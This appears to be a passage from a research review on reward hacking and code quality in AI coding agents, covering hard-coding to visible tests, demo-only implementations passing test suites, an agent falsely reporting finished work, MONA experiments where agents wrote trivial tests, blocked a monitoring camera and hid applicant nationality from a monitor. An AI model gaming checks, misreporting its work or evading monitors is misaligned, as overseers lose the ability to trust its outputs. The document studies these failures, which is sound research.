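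Most of the shortcuts on the Qwen Team's list aren't hard-coding either, so the team's figures on individual behaviours are more informative about it. Before adding the monitor, the team had closed some obvious leaks, for example by removing later changes from each project's history. Of the attempts it then examined, 60 per cent passed. About 30 per cent showed signs of fitting the code to the visible tests, and 52 per cent of these passed. In 4 per cent the agent had retrieved an existing solution, and 72 per cent of these passed. So fitting code to the visible tests was associated with lower reward, while retrieving a solution was still associated with higher reward. This doesn't prove that overfitting lowered the score, since agents may resort to it on problems they can't solve.

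The same team also compared judges for web pages, which have no simple set of tests. Judges that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and a model trained on their scores wrote longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page like a user didn't have this effect, and the model trained with it also did better on test tasks. Writing longer code isn't hard-coding either, but this is one of the cleaner examples of a shortcut disappearing because the check improved while the episode stayed the same.

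### Tests that pass without the requested library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what happens when an honest set of tests measures something slightly different from what the user asked for. The researchers gave agents a working data table written in one web framework, React, and asked for the same table in another, Angular, as a library that other programmers could build into their own applications. They had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as sorting rows and resizing columns, and a correct version would pass all of them. The agents never saw the tests' code.

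The experiment had 18 runs with GitHub's Copilot agent, nine using Claude Opus 4.7 and nine using GPT-5.5. In a third of the runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In another third, it could run the tests and see the names of the ones that failed, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last third, it had the same access but looser instructions.

Without the tests, all six agents wrote real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. The agents had checked their work with small tests of their own, which covered the internal logic but not what happens when someone clicks, drags or types in the table. One considered testing in a browser but decided the small tests were enough. The agents stopped working when their own tests passed.

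With access to the tests, eleven of the twelve agents ran them and scored 221 or 222. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests have to run on a demo, a small application that uses the library. Many agents put the behaviour directly in the demo. In seven of the twelve runs, at least one of the four features the researchers audited worked only in the demo. Either the library had no version of the feature, or the demo never used it. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, but the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete.

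The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so they hadn't been testing the library. In a Claude run whose demo did use its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

In both cases, the agent built as much as its current check required. Without the tests, that check was too narrow to reveal the missing behaviour. With them, it covered the behaviour but not where it was implemented. The instructions made some difference for Claude: its library survived in all three runs with the stricter wording and in one of three with the looser wording. For GPT-5.5, the problem occurred under both. This is only a hint, because each group had three runs and the two sets of instructions differed in several ways.

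Ma and colleagues don't call the result reward hacking, because the tests are accurate and contain no loophole. That distinction is useful for describing the tests, but it doesn't help someone who scores agents by them. An agent could score 222 without a working library, so the score is a misspecified measure of the requested job. The check could have included the disabling trick when the agent handed over the code, which would have shown that the library was unused without waiting for a later task.

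### Is hard-coding a specification failure?

The evidence mostly supports calling hard-coding a misspecified reward problem. Hard-coded answers are already wrong when the agent delivers them, and Farquhar and colleagues class hard-coding as a one-step hack. In the compiler run, the fake and real programs swapped places as soon as hidden tests decided the ranking. Helff and colleagues' training experiment with logic puzzles provides the missing causal evidence, because the same model learned the shortcut under a weak check but not under a better one.

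Although no finite check is perfect, a check can deter hard-coding by making honest work earn more reward on average. In the invoice example, the lookup table earns 0.9 under the visible tests and the pasted parser earns 0.8. Suppose an eleventh, hidden invoice appears in some share q of episodes, and an all-or-nothing score gives the table 0 when it does. The table then earns 0.9 − q on average, so the parser earns more when q is above 0.1. Heuristic solutions are harder to deter this way, because they may handle the hidden invoice too.

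Stronger optimisation is a bigger problem. An earlier study included with *SpecBench* let agents speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, then measured whether the full program ran faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a gain on the small test was 26 percentage points higher than the share where the full program ran faster. After 100 steps, the gap was 58 points. Asking the agent to review its own work for hacking, without changing the scoring, cut the rate of false gains from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent in one version. In a second set of tasks, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

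In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can keep working as agents improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. The graphics study and the late collapse in the Qwen Team's own training run both support this. But each new exploit still works because the check doesn't match the job when the work is scored, and scoring a later task with the same weak tests wouldn't fix that mismatch. A growing list of exploits is therefore a reason to expect repeated work on the checks, but it isn't evidence that a short horizon is the cause.

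Some agents also leave work unfinished when there is no test to game, as the six Angular libraries show. The same models passed 221 or 222 tests once they could see which ones failed, so inability alone doesn't explain the unfinished work. The agents stopped checking their own work too early. One GPT-5.5 agent could have run the tests but never did, and its library passed 161, in line with the runs that had no access. Ma and colleagues can't say whether training on test scores taught the models to rely on someone else's checks. They suggest measuring how much of a program's behaviour an agent's own tests cover, which would detect unfinished work that a count of hard-coded answers misses. A project's maintainers may still reject code that is complete and correct.

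## What still goes wrong when the code works today

METR (March 2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, asked how often a real project would accept patches that pass a benchmark's tests. It recruited four active maintainers of Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people had checked. Two maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

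METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests. For comparison, it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted therefore scores 50 per cent. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

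Maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, all of which their own projects had merged, so a single review is noisy. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this standard, and the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores. The reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches and judged them kindly, in which case the real gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

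### Wrong code and untidy code

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults in what the code does today. Broader tests could have caught them before the review, so these faults point to a weak check. Only the quality objections might concern problems that appear only later.

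Functional errors and poor code quality were both common reasons for rejection. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR's report as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were due to basic functional errors. The mix of problems also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

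Nobody went on to extend these patches, so a quality objection is only a possible sign of later problems. A maintainer who rejects duplicated code is estimating how much extra work it will cause later, like the reviewer in the invoice example who adds the value of the follow-up to today's score. Other quality objections concern conventions that may never slow anyone down.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the quality problems. If nobody tells an agent about a project's conventions, it may break them whatever its reward horizon was.

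The models METR tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest later repeat is a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 repositories set the criteria for whether they would merge a patch. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest subset. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two results don't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The score also doesn't separate wrong code from code that is merely untidy.

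### What happens after a merge

Studies can follow merged code for months. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 commits (saved changes) from 6,299 GitHub repositories, all carrying explicit marks of one of five AI assistants. They ran static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, on the files before and after each commit, and found that the commits had introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3 per cent were code smells, patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to understand or change. Correctness errors made up 6.0 per cent and security issues 4.7 per cent. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7 per cent remained in the latest version of the repository.

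The commits removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added. But they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

Most correctness issues were already bugs on the day of the commit. More than four fifths of them were references to undefined variables or names. In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, the agent Devin wrote a call with an undefined variable, which crashed the program whenever that line ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. The problem surfaced late only because no check had run that line earlier.

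The survival figures don't measure harm either. An unused variable can sit in a file for years without causing problems. The study followed only AI commits, so it doesn't show whether human-written issues last as long. Survival also hardly depended on age, at 21.3 per cent for issues less than three months old and 22.8 per cent for those older than nine months.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) found a similar mixture in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. The study's tool reported 1,059 code smells and 48 bugs, and put 41 of the bugs in its most severe category. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which fails as soon as it runs. The most common smell was the same text repeated in several places, a small version of the pasted parser. Agents that seemed to write worse code had mostly made larger changes. The study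 didn't examine human fixes or later maintenance.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds of a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' merges. If 10 per cent of human merges needed a fix, about 15 per cent of the agents' would. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6 per cent of the fixes. At the time of the merge, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others.

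A fix usually repairs something that was already wrong, so these results are better evidence of missed faults than of code that is hard to extend. Missed faults are likely because AI code often comes with weak tests. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 test-file changes in agents' pull requests. In 80.2 per cent, the tests had weak or no explicit assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that most of the merged tests for agents' performance fixes also pass on the unfixed code, so they can't show that the fix worked.

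### The same follow-up on human and agent code

To find out whether the code itself makes later work harder, someone has to attempt the same change on two working versions of it. Patel and colleagues do this with CodeThread, a method that turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps.

The researchers start with a project just before a known change and delete the bodies of some functions, leaving only their names and inputs. A language model describes what the functions should do, and an agent fills them in. This gives two versions of the project, one with the agent's code and one with the original human code. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the coming change, so that it hasn't already made that change. The same model then attempts the original benchmark task on each version.

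They applied this to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Two consist of bug fixes, SWE-bench Pro has longer changes across several files, and FeatBench has new features to add. The figures below are the percentage-point changes in success rate when a model builds on its own code instead of the human code. They cover the tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
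|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7 dropped the most, from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better on its own code in two comparisons, Claude did in one, and MiniMax tied in one.

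Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. On FeatBench's 16 shared tasks, Claude's gain is one task and GPT-5's drop is two. Each gap on SWE-bench Multilingual is also one task. Pooling all the tasks each model attempted gives a steadier estimate, with success rates of about 53 per cent on human code and 48 per cent on agent code.

Refactoring tasks (restructuring code without changing what it does) had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, compared with 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. Refactoring depends most directly on the structure of the inherited code, so the larger drop fits the idea that this structure matters, but only 70 of the tasks were pure refactoring.

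Across all models and benchmarks, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The follow-up succeeded only on the human code in 292 of them (64.3 per cent) and only on the agent code in the other 162. Each model ran once per version, so some of these differences are due to chance. Chance should favour each version about equally, which leaves an excess of around 130 cases in favour of the human code.

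If untidy code caused that excess, the usual measures of untidiness should predict it. Patel and colleagues tried four, including the number of executable statements and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. They fitted a statistical model to 405 of the differing cases and found that none of the four, measured on the first version of the code, helped predict a win for the human code. In the cases where the human code won, the follow-up patch tended to be longer on agent code, but a longer patch could equally be a sign that the agent was struggling.

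### Behaviour that the tests missed

In the first version, the clearest predictor of the human code winning was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. With such a change, the odds that the human code won were 1.83 times as high (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the human and agent code won equally often without such a change, the human code would win about 65 per cent of the differing cases with one.

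In one case, a human-written function reported a failure to its caller. The agent's version instead printed the error and carried on if the message contained certain words. In another, the agent disabled a menu option that the human version left active, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. The agent later disabled a new option in the same way, and nine follow-up tests failed as a result.

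These failures appear in the follow-up, but the behaviour had already changed on the first day, when a test that clicked the menu option would have exposed the difference. The two versions behaved the same only on the inputs that the existing tests covered.

To see how often such differences caused the failures, the researchers took the 262 human wins in which the agent's first version differed from the human one in more than style, and had a language model read the patches and test results. In 54 cases (20.6 per cent), the model judged that the difference had survived into the final code and caused the failing test. It found no connection in 195 cases (74.4 per cent), and in most of the rest the result was unclear. The researchers had checked 50 of the model's earlier labels for the differences in behaviour and confirmed 48 of the classifications that mattered. They report no such check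 of its judgements about causes.

So at least some of the apparent future harm is a failure of today's check. The share could be larger than a fifth, because many of the 262 failures may be due to chance. If only the excess of around 130 cases reflects real harm, 54 would be about two fifths of them. That is a rough upper limit, because some of the agent code's wins were probably real advantages, in which case more than 130 cases were harmful.

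Whether the agent was at fault is a separate question. A sound check covers only what the user requested, and the agent worked from a description that another model wrote. If that description didn't say how to handle bad input, the agent's choice may have been reasonable, and the remedy is a clearer request.

### When earlier work passes its own tests

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026) tests the same idea with paired runs on its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, using five coding systems with two models each. On average, a system's success on the new task was 5.6 points lower when it started from its own code instead of the developers', a drop close to the pooled CodeThread figure. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the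 drop.

The researchers then separated the later tasks by whether the agent's code already failed tests from earlier tasks. The agents never saw these tests. The two middle columns count a task as solved only if all earlier tests pass too.

| Code left by the agent | Later tasks | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code | Change on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
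| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

When the inherited code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage nearly disappeared. In two thirds of the cases it hadn't passed them all, and the agents almost never fixed the old faults. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests that same day. On the next task the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. Someone who looked only at the second task might have blamed that failure on poor maintainability.

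About a quarter of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, where a test may fail only because the code doesn't use the name the developers chose. The researchers still found a 4.4-point loss on new tasks when they counted only inherited code that ran but gave wrong results.

This result suggests that missed behaviour explains most of the apparent harm to later work. A further loss of a few points is still possible, since the interval for the change on the new task alone runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points for the 647 tasks. These tasks are also easier, since agents solved more than half of them when they started from the developers' code, and untidy code may do more harm on harder tasks.

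The result also seems to conflict with CodeThread, where agent code did worse although it had passed its tests. SWE-Maintain may have better tests. Each of its tasks comes with tests that fail without the requested change and trace back to the instruction, while CodeThread relies on whatever tests of existing behaviour the benchmark has. Alternatively, CodeThread may be better at exposing poor structure, because its follow-up builds directly on functions the agent has just written, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain don't depend on the earlier ones. Running CodeThread again with stronger first-day tests would help decide between these explanations, since the tests would be the reason if the drop vanished.

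### Costs that appear only with later code

To classify a failed follow-up, a team can run the input that exposed the failure on the code as it stood on the first day. If the old code gives the wrong result, the original check missed a fault. If it gives the right result and the failure depends on code added later, the problem arose later. The disabled menu option gives the wrong result on the first day. The pasted date parser gives the right one, since both copies work until someone updates only one of them.

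The SWE-Maintain case of a change that passed two tasks and broke on the third is harder to classify. An agent had to make a job-scheduling module run under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole module, whereas the agent replaced it only inside the function that the task used. When new code that relied on `xrange` arrived later, 8 of 10 tests failed on an unrelated task. No test could have run that code on the first day, so the problem could only appear later. But the developers had written the new code to fit their own version of the module. Programmers working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name as soon as they ran their code, and the fix takes one line.

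Security problems can also appear later. In a project called hysteria2, GitHub Copilot wrote a command that passes the whole line to the operating system's shell. Liu and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily exploitable yet, but it becomes exploitable if user input ever reaches the command. A test of the current behaviour would pass, but static analysis can already flag the pattern.

Code that works today might also make later tasks take more work without making them fail. On the 325 tasks that agents solved from both starting points in SWE-Maintain, they used only about 3 per cent more tokens when working from their own code, though one system, OpenHands, used 19 per cent more. The researchers found no property of the agents' earlier changes, such as their size or how far they strayed from the files the developers had changed, that made the next task harder. The next task did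 go better when the earlier change had already reached the functions that task needed. That result is tentative, because the researchers examined 24 relationships and only four stood out, when about one would by chance.

The study advises developers to keep earlier tests running and not to spend effort reviewing agent code for style. The results support the first recommendation but are too limited to support the second. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, small enough for an agent to find every copy of a duplicated function. In both this study and CodeThread, only agents did the later work, so neither measures how long a person takes to understand the code.

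Neither experiment changed the training reward, so if agents do leave code that is harder to extend, neither can show whether a short reward horizon is the reason.

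## A longer horizon with the same checks

Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing training experiment. They trained agents on identical rewards and changed only how far into the future rewards counted toward each action's credit. Their horizons cover the steps of a single job, not a series of tasks on the same code, so the experiment can't show whether agents learn to write maintainable code. It does show what a longer horizon can do when the checks stay flawed.

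### Writing the tests, then the program

In their coding task, an agent solves short Python problems, such as sorting a list. It first writes ten tests, which a fixed language model scores for validity and correctness but not for coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests exercise together. Then the agent writes the program. The program's score is the fraction of those ten tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. This score counts ten times as much as the score for the tests.

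Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the choice of tests also gets credit for what the program earns afterwards. The alternative that the researchers propose, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), gives each step credit only for its own reward:

reward for a step = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what happens next. In the coding task, the score for the tests plays the part of the approval, because tests matter only as a way to get a working program. Leaving out discounting, the credit looks like this:

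| Step | Ordinary reinforcement learning | One-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Score for tests + score for program | Score for tests |
| Writing the program | Score for program | Score for program |

Suppose the agent can write either ten varied tests, of which its program would pass eight, or ten copies of one easy test that its program would always pass. Every test in both sets is valid and correct, so the judge scores the sets equally. With the longer horizon, the program earns 1.0 on the easy set and 0.8 on the varied set, so the agent gains by choosing the easy set. With the one-step horizon, the agent gets the same credit for writing either set.

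The agents with the longer horizon learned to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, one of them was given a sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the call to Python's sorting function also made the program eight characters shorter, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later in training, these agents repeated a single test and wrote programs that returned a constant.

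The one-step agents kept their tests more varied, and on the sorting problem their program simply sorted the list. They earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests of good quality. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

The one-step reward does not favour varied tests, however. The one-step agents probably wrote them because Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model behind both kinds of agent, already tended to, and the training did not discourage this.

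Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is several generations old, and deliberately weakened it with a prompt saying that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, the model already handled such problems so well that training had nothing to improve. They report that with an ordinary prompt, the agent still learns the hack under the longer horizon but not under the one-step horizon, where it learns nothing new. They also suspect that the odd prompt changes what the model tries during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a longer horizon can cause a shortcut, but little evidence of how often this would happen with a current coding agent.

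### Hard-coding with a one-step horizon

The sloppy sorting program scores well only because the tests are easy, so writing easy tests and then a sloppy program is a multi-step hack. Hard-coding doesn't require an earlier step, so it is still possible with a one-step horizon.

The one-step agents' good results on held-out tests suggest that they mostly didn't hard-code, possibly because of the penalty for long code. If each stored answer takes about 40 characters, ten of them reduce reward by 0.8, while a 100-character function that solves the problem reduces it by 0.2. The agent with the longer horizon had already avoided this penalty, because ten copies of one test need only one stored answer. Returning that constant is also hard-coding, so in this task the longer horizon reduced the length penalty for hard-coding.

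The researchers accept single-step hacks on practical grounds, because these are often easier to detect and prevent. This assumes that the designer has picked steps small enough to judge accurately. A whole patch to a large project may be too big a step, because many hard-coded and half-working solutions pass ordinary test suites.

### Longer horizons in a grid world

With language models, the researchers could run only two steps per episode. To vary the horizon more widely, they built a small game on a four-by-four grid. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. It can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the point for the second box always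 outweighs the penalty for the extra steps.

The horizon in this game ranged from one step to the whole episode. Each agent also received an approval score based on the behaviour of another agent that already did the job as intended. The one-step agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera.

A short horizon works well only when the approval is good. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which most agents did the job without cheating. Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. The safe range also depended on the cheat. When agents needed two or three boxes to block the camera, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know which cheats exist can't calculate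 the longest safe horizon.

An agent might avoid a hack only because it never found it during training. To rule this out, the researchers took an agent that always blocked the camera and continued its training with a one-step horizon. It unlearned the trick in about as many training steps as a new agent needs to learn the task. They show the best of three attempts and say that the others looked similar. So at least in this game, the shorter horizon removes the incentive to block the camera.

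A longer horizon doesn't always produce a hack. Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected agents rewarded over the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled a high spending limit by opening with a bid of 0.0001, but they always went back to bidding normally. The researchers blame their training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other tasks.

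### Approval based on what happens next

An overseer could evaluate the agent's first step by having a separate, fixed model finish the job and using the result as the approval for that step, instead of predicting how the step will turn out. The trained agent still has a one-step horizon, and it can't make plans that rely on its own later actions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on loan applications. The agent first summarises an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any hint of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision matched the applicant's finances 70 per cent of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. Each right decision scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

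Agents trained with the longer horizon scored above this limit. They described the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then used the difference in the second step. The monitor almost never detected this. One-step agents with ordinary approval scored about 0.4 and didn't use nationality.

When approval was based on a fixed model's decisions, the one-step agents also learned the trick. Although they couldn't coordinate with themselves, they influenced the fixed model by writing more negative summaries for English applicants, which led it to reject those applicants.

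This was not a coding task, but a trainer could use a similar scheme for coding: give each patch to a fixed agent, have it attempt a follow-up task, and add the follow-up's test score to the patch's reward. This would reward maintainability without a longer episode. If the follow-up tests were weak, though, the agent being trained could earn reward by making them easy to game, for example by leaving a table of likely answers where the fixed agent would copy it.

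The MONA paper describes a range of approval methods. At one end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the job and judges whether the agent's step helps. At the other, the overseer plays out the whole episode and uses the final reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. It is still unclear how far a designer can move towards observed outcomes before reward hacking returns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up that reproduces the grid-world work, studies this question using approval scores learned by a model. It tests only the grid world, so the coding result still depends on the original experiment.

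### What the approval method costs

An agent with a one-step horizon will almost always get less measured reward than one trained on the whole episode. This did no harm in the coding task, because the agent trained on the whole episode got its extra reward from easy tests. But when the measured reward is accurate, getting less of it means doing the task less well. The researchers give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depends on human approval would probably never learn such a move, because no expert would have approved of it.

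Some guarantees limit the loss. If the approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to collect, the one-step agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward in every situation. If the approval equals the best achievable future reward, the one-step agent is optimal, as with a perfect guess in Cheng and colleagues' method. Both results assume perfect training, and neither protects against faults in the reward used to calculate the approval.

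Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems. They think monitoring and correcting the reward are enough for now, and that the method will become necessary once agents can find strategies that no overseer understands.

For a coding agent, the approval might come from a reviewer who scores how easy a patch will be to extend. A reviewer can see that a parser appears twice, but it's much harder to judge a structure whose benefits depend on requests over the next year. An agent trained on approval has no reason to discover good structures that its reviewer would mark down.

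### Longer work under an unchanged reward

A different kind of experiment gives an already trained agent a long series of tasks. *SlopCodeBench* has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new part of the specification and has to extend its earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic repairs. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python has to rewrite it at the second checkpoint.

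The agent never sees the tests. Only the files carry over from one checkpoint to the next, not the agent's earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes every decision about structure.

To measure structure, the researchers first calculate a mass for each function f:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Structural erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in complex functions:

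erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 with 36 lines, and three functions of complexity 4 with 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 3 = 12. Erosion is 72/108, or 0.67.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

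verbosity = lines flagged or duplicated / all lines

A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a program of 100 lines has 30 duplicated lines and 20 flagged lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 0.40.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8 per cent of the checkpoints, where solving means passing all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. Without the earlier tests, its rate was 28.1 per cent, so part of the difficulty comes from faults that the agent carries forward.

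The code's structure also got worse. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches.

An earlier version of the benchmark produced a real case like the pasted date parser. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about that version, describes a circuit simulator written by Claude Opus 4.5. At the third checkpoint, the agent wrote a 65-line function to read numbers. The fourth checkpoint required a third value, X, for unknown signals, and the agent wrote a second function of 75 lines with much the same structure. The post argues that adding one option to the original function would have been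 enough. Over the remaining checkpoints, the agent added more than 4,500 lines and never merged the two functions. It never had to change them either, so this duplication caused no visible problems within the benchmark.

### How human projects compare

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects, with up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
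|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in level is large. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. The difference in growth is harder to interpret, because a step for an agent is a new feature in a small, young program, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. Many of the human projects are also large and old, so a single change moves the average less. The benchmark has no human solutions to its own problems, so it doesn't allow the comparison Patel and colleagues made when they gave models the same follow-up on human and agent code.

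The erosion score also barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will succeed. Its correlation with the pass rate there is −0.018, where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean that erosion reliably predicts failure. The number of lines is a better predictor, at −0.212. Erosion also correlates weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.167, compared with 0.502 for the number of lines. The scores measure untidiness in code, but on this evidence that untidiness doesn't do much harm within three to eight checkpoints.

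None of this tests the reward horizon, because *SlopCodeBench* gives longer work to models that were already trained and doesn't change what they learned to value. The standard prompt also discourages planning ahead, since it includes a request for a program that fully solves the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do."

### Asking for better code

The researchers tried two other prompts on three of the models. The anti-slop prompt tells the agent to avoid bad habits such as deep nesting, trivial wrappers and overlong functions. The plan-first prompt tells it to plan before coding and clean up the code at the end.

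| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
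| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts made the code tidier by these measures. The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect, partly because it names the things the scores penalise. With either prompt, the agents started with better code, but it still got worse as they extended it, except for GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 per cent on average.

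Neither prompt helped the agents solve more checkpoints. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer of the 196 with the anti-slop prompt, but this drop of 5.6 points, plus or minus 6.4, may be chance.

These models can evidently write tidier code than they do by default, so inability can't fully explain the untidiness. The continued decline has several possible causes. An agent that begins each checkpoint without its earlier conversation may find it easier to add a branch than to reorganise code it doesn't remember writing. Programs also tend to become more complex as they gain features, which happened in more than half of the human projects. A short reward horizon could contribute too, but we can't tell from prompts whether it does.

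### Two benchmarks based on real projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as EvoClaw, replays the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones. Each milestone is a group of related changes, and an agent has to build later ones on its own earlier work. Models that scored above 80 per cent on isolated tasks scored at most 38.03 per cent when they worked continuously.

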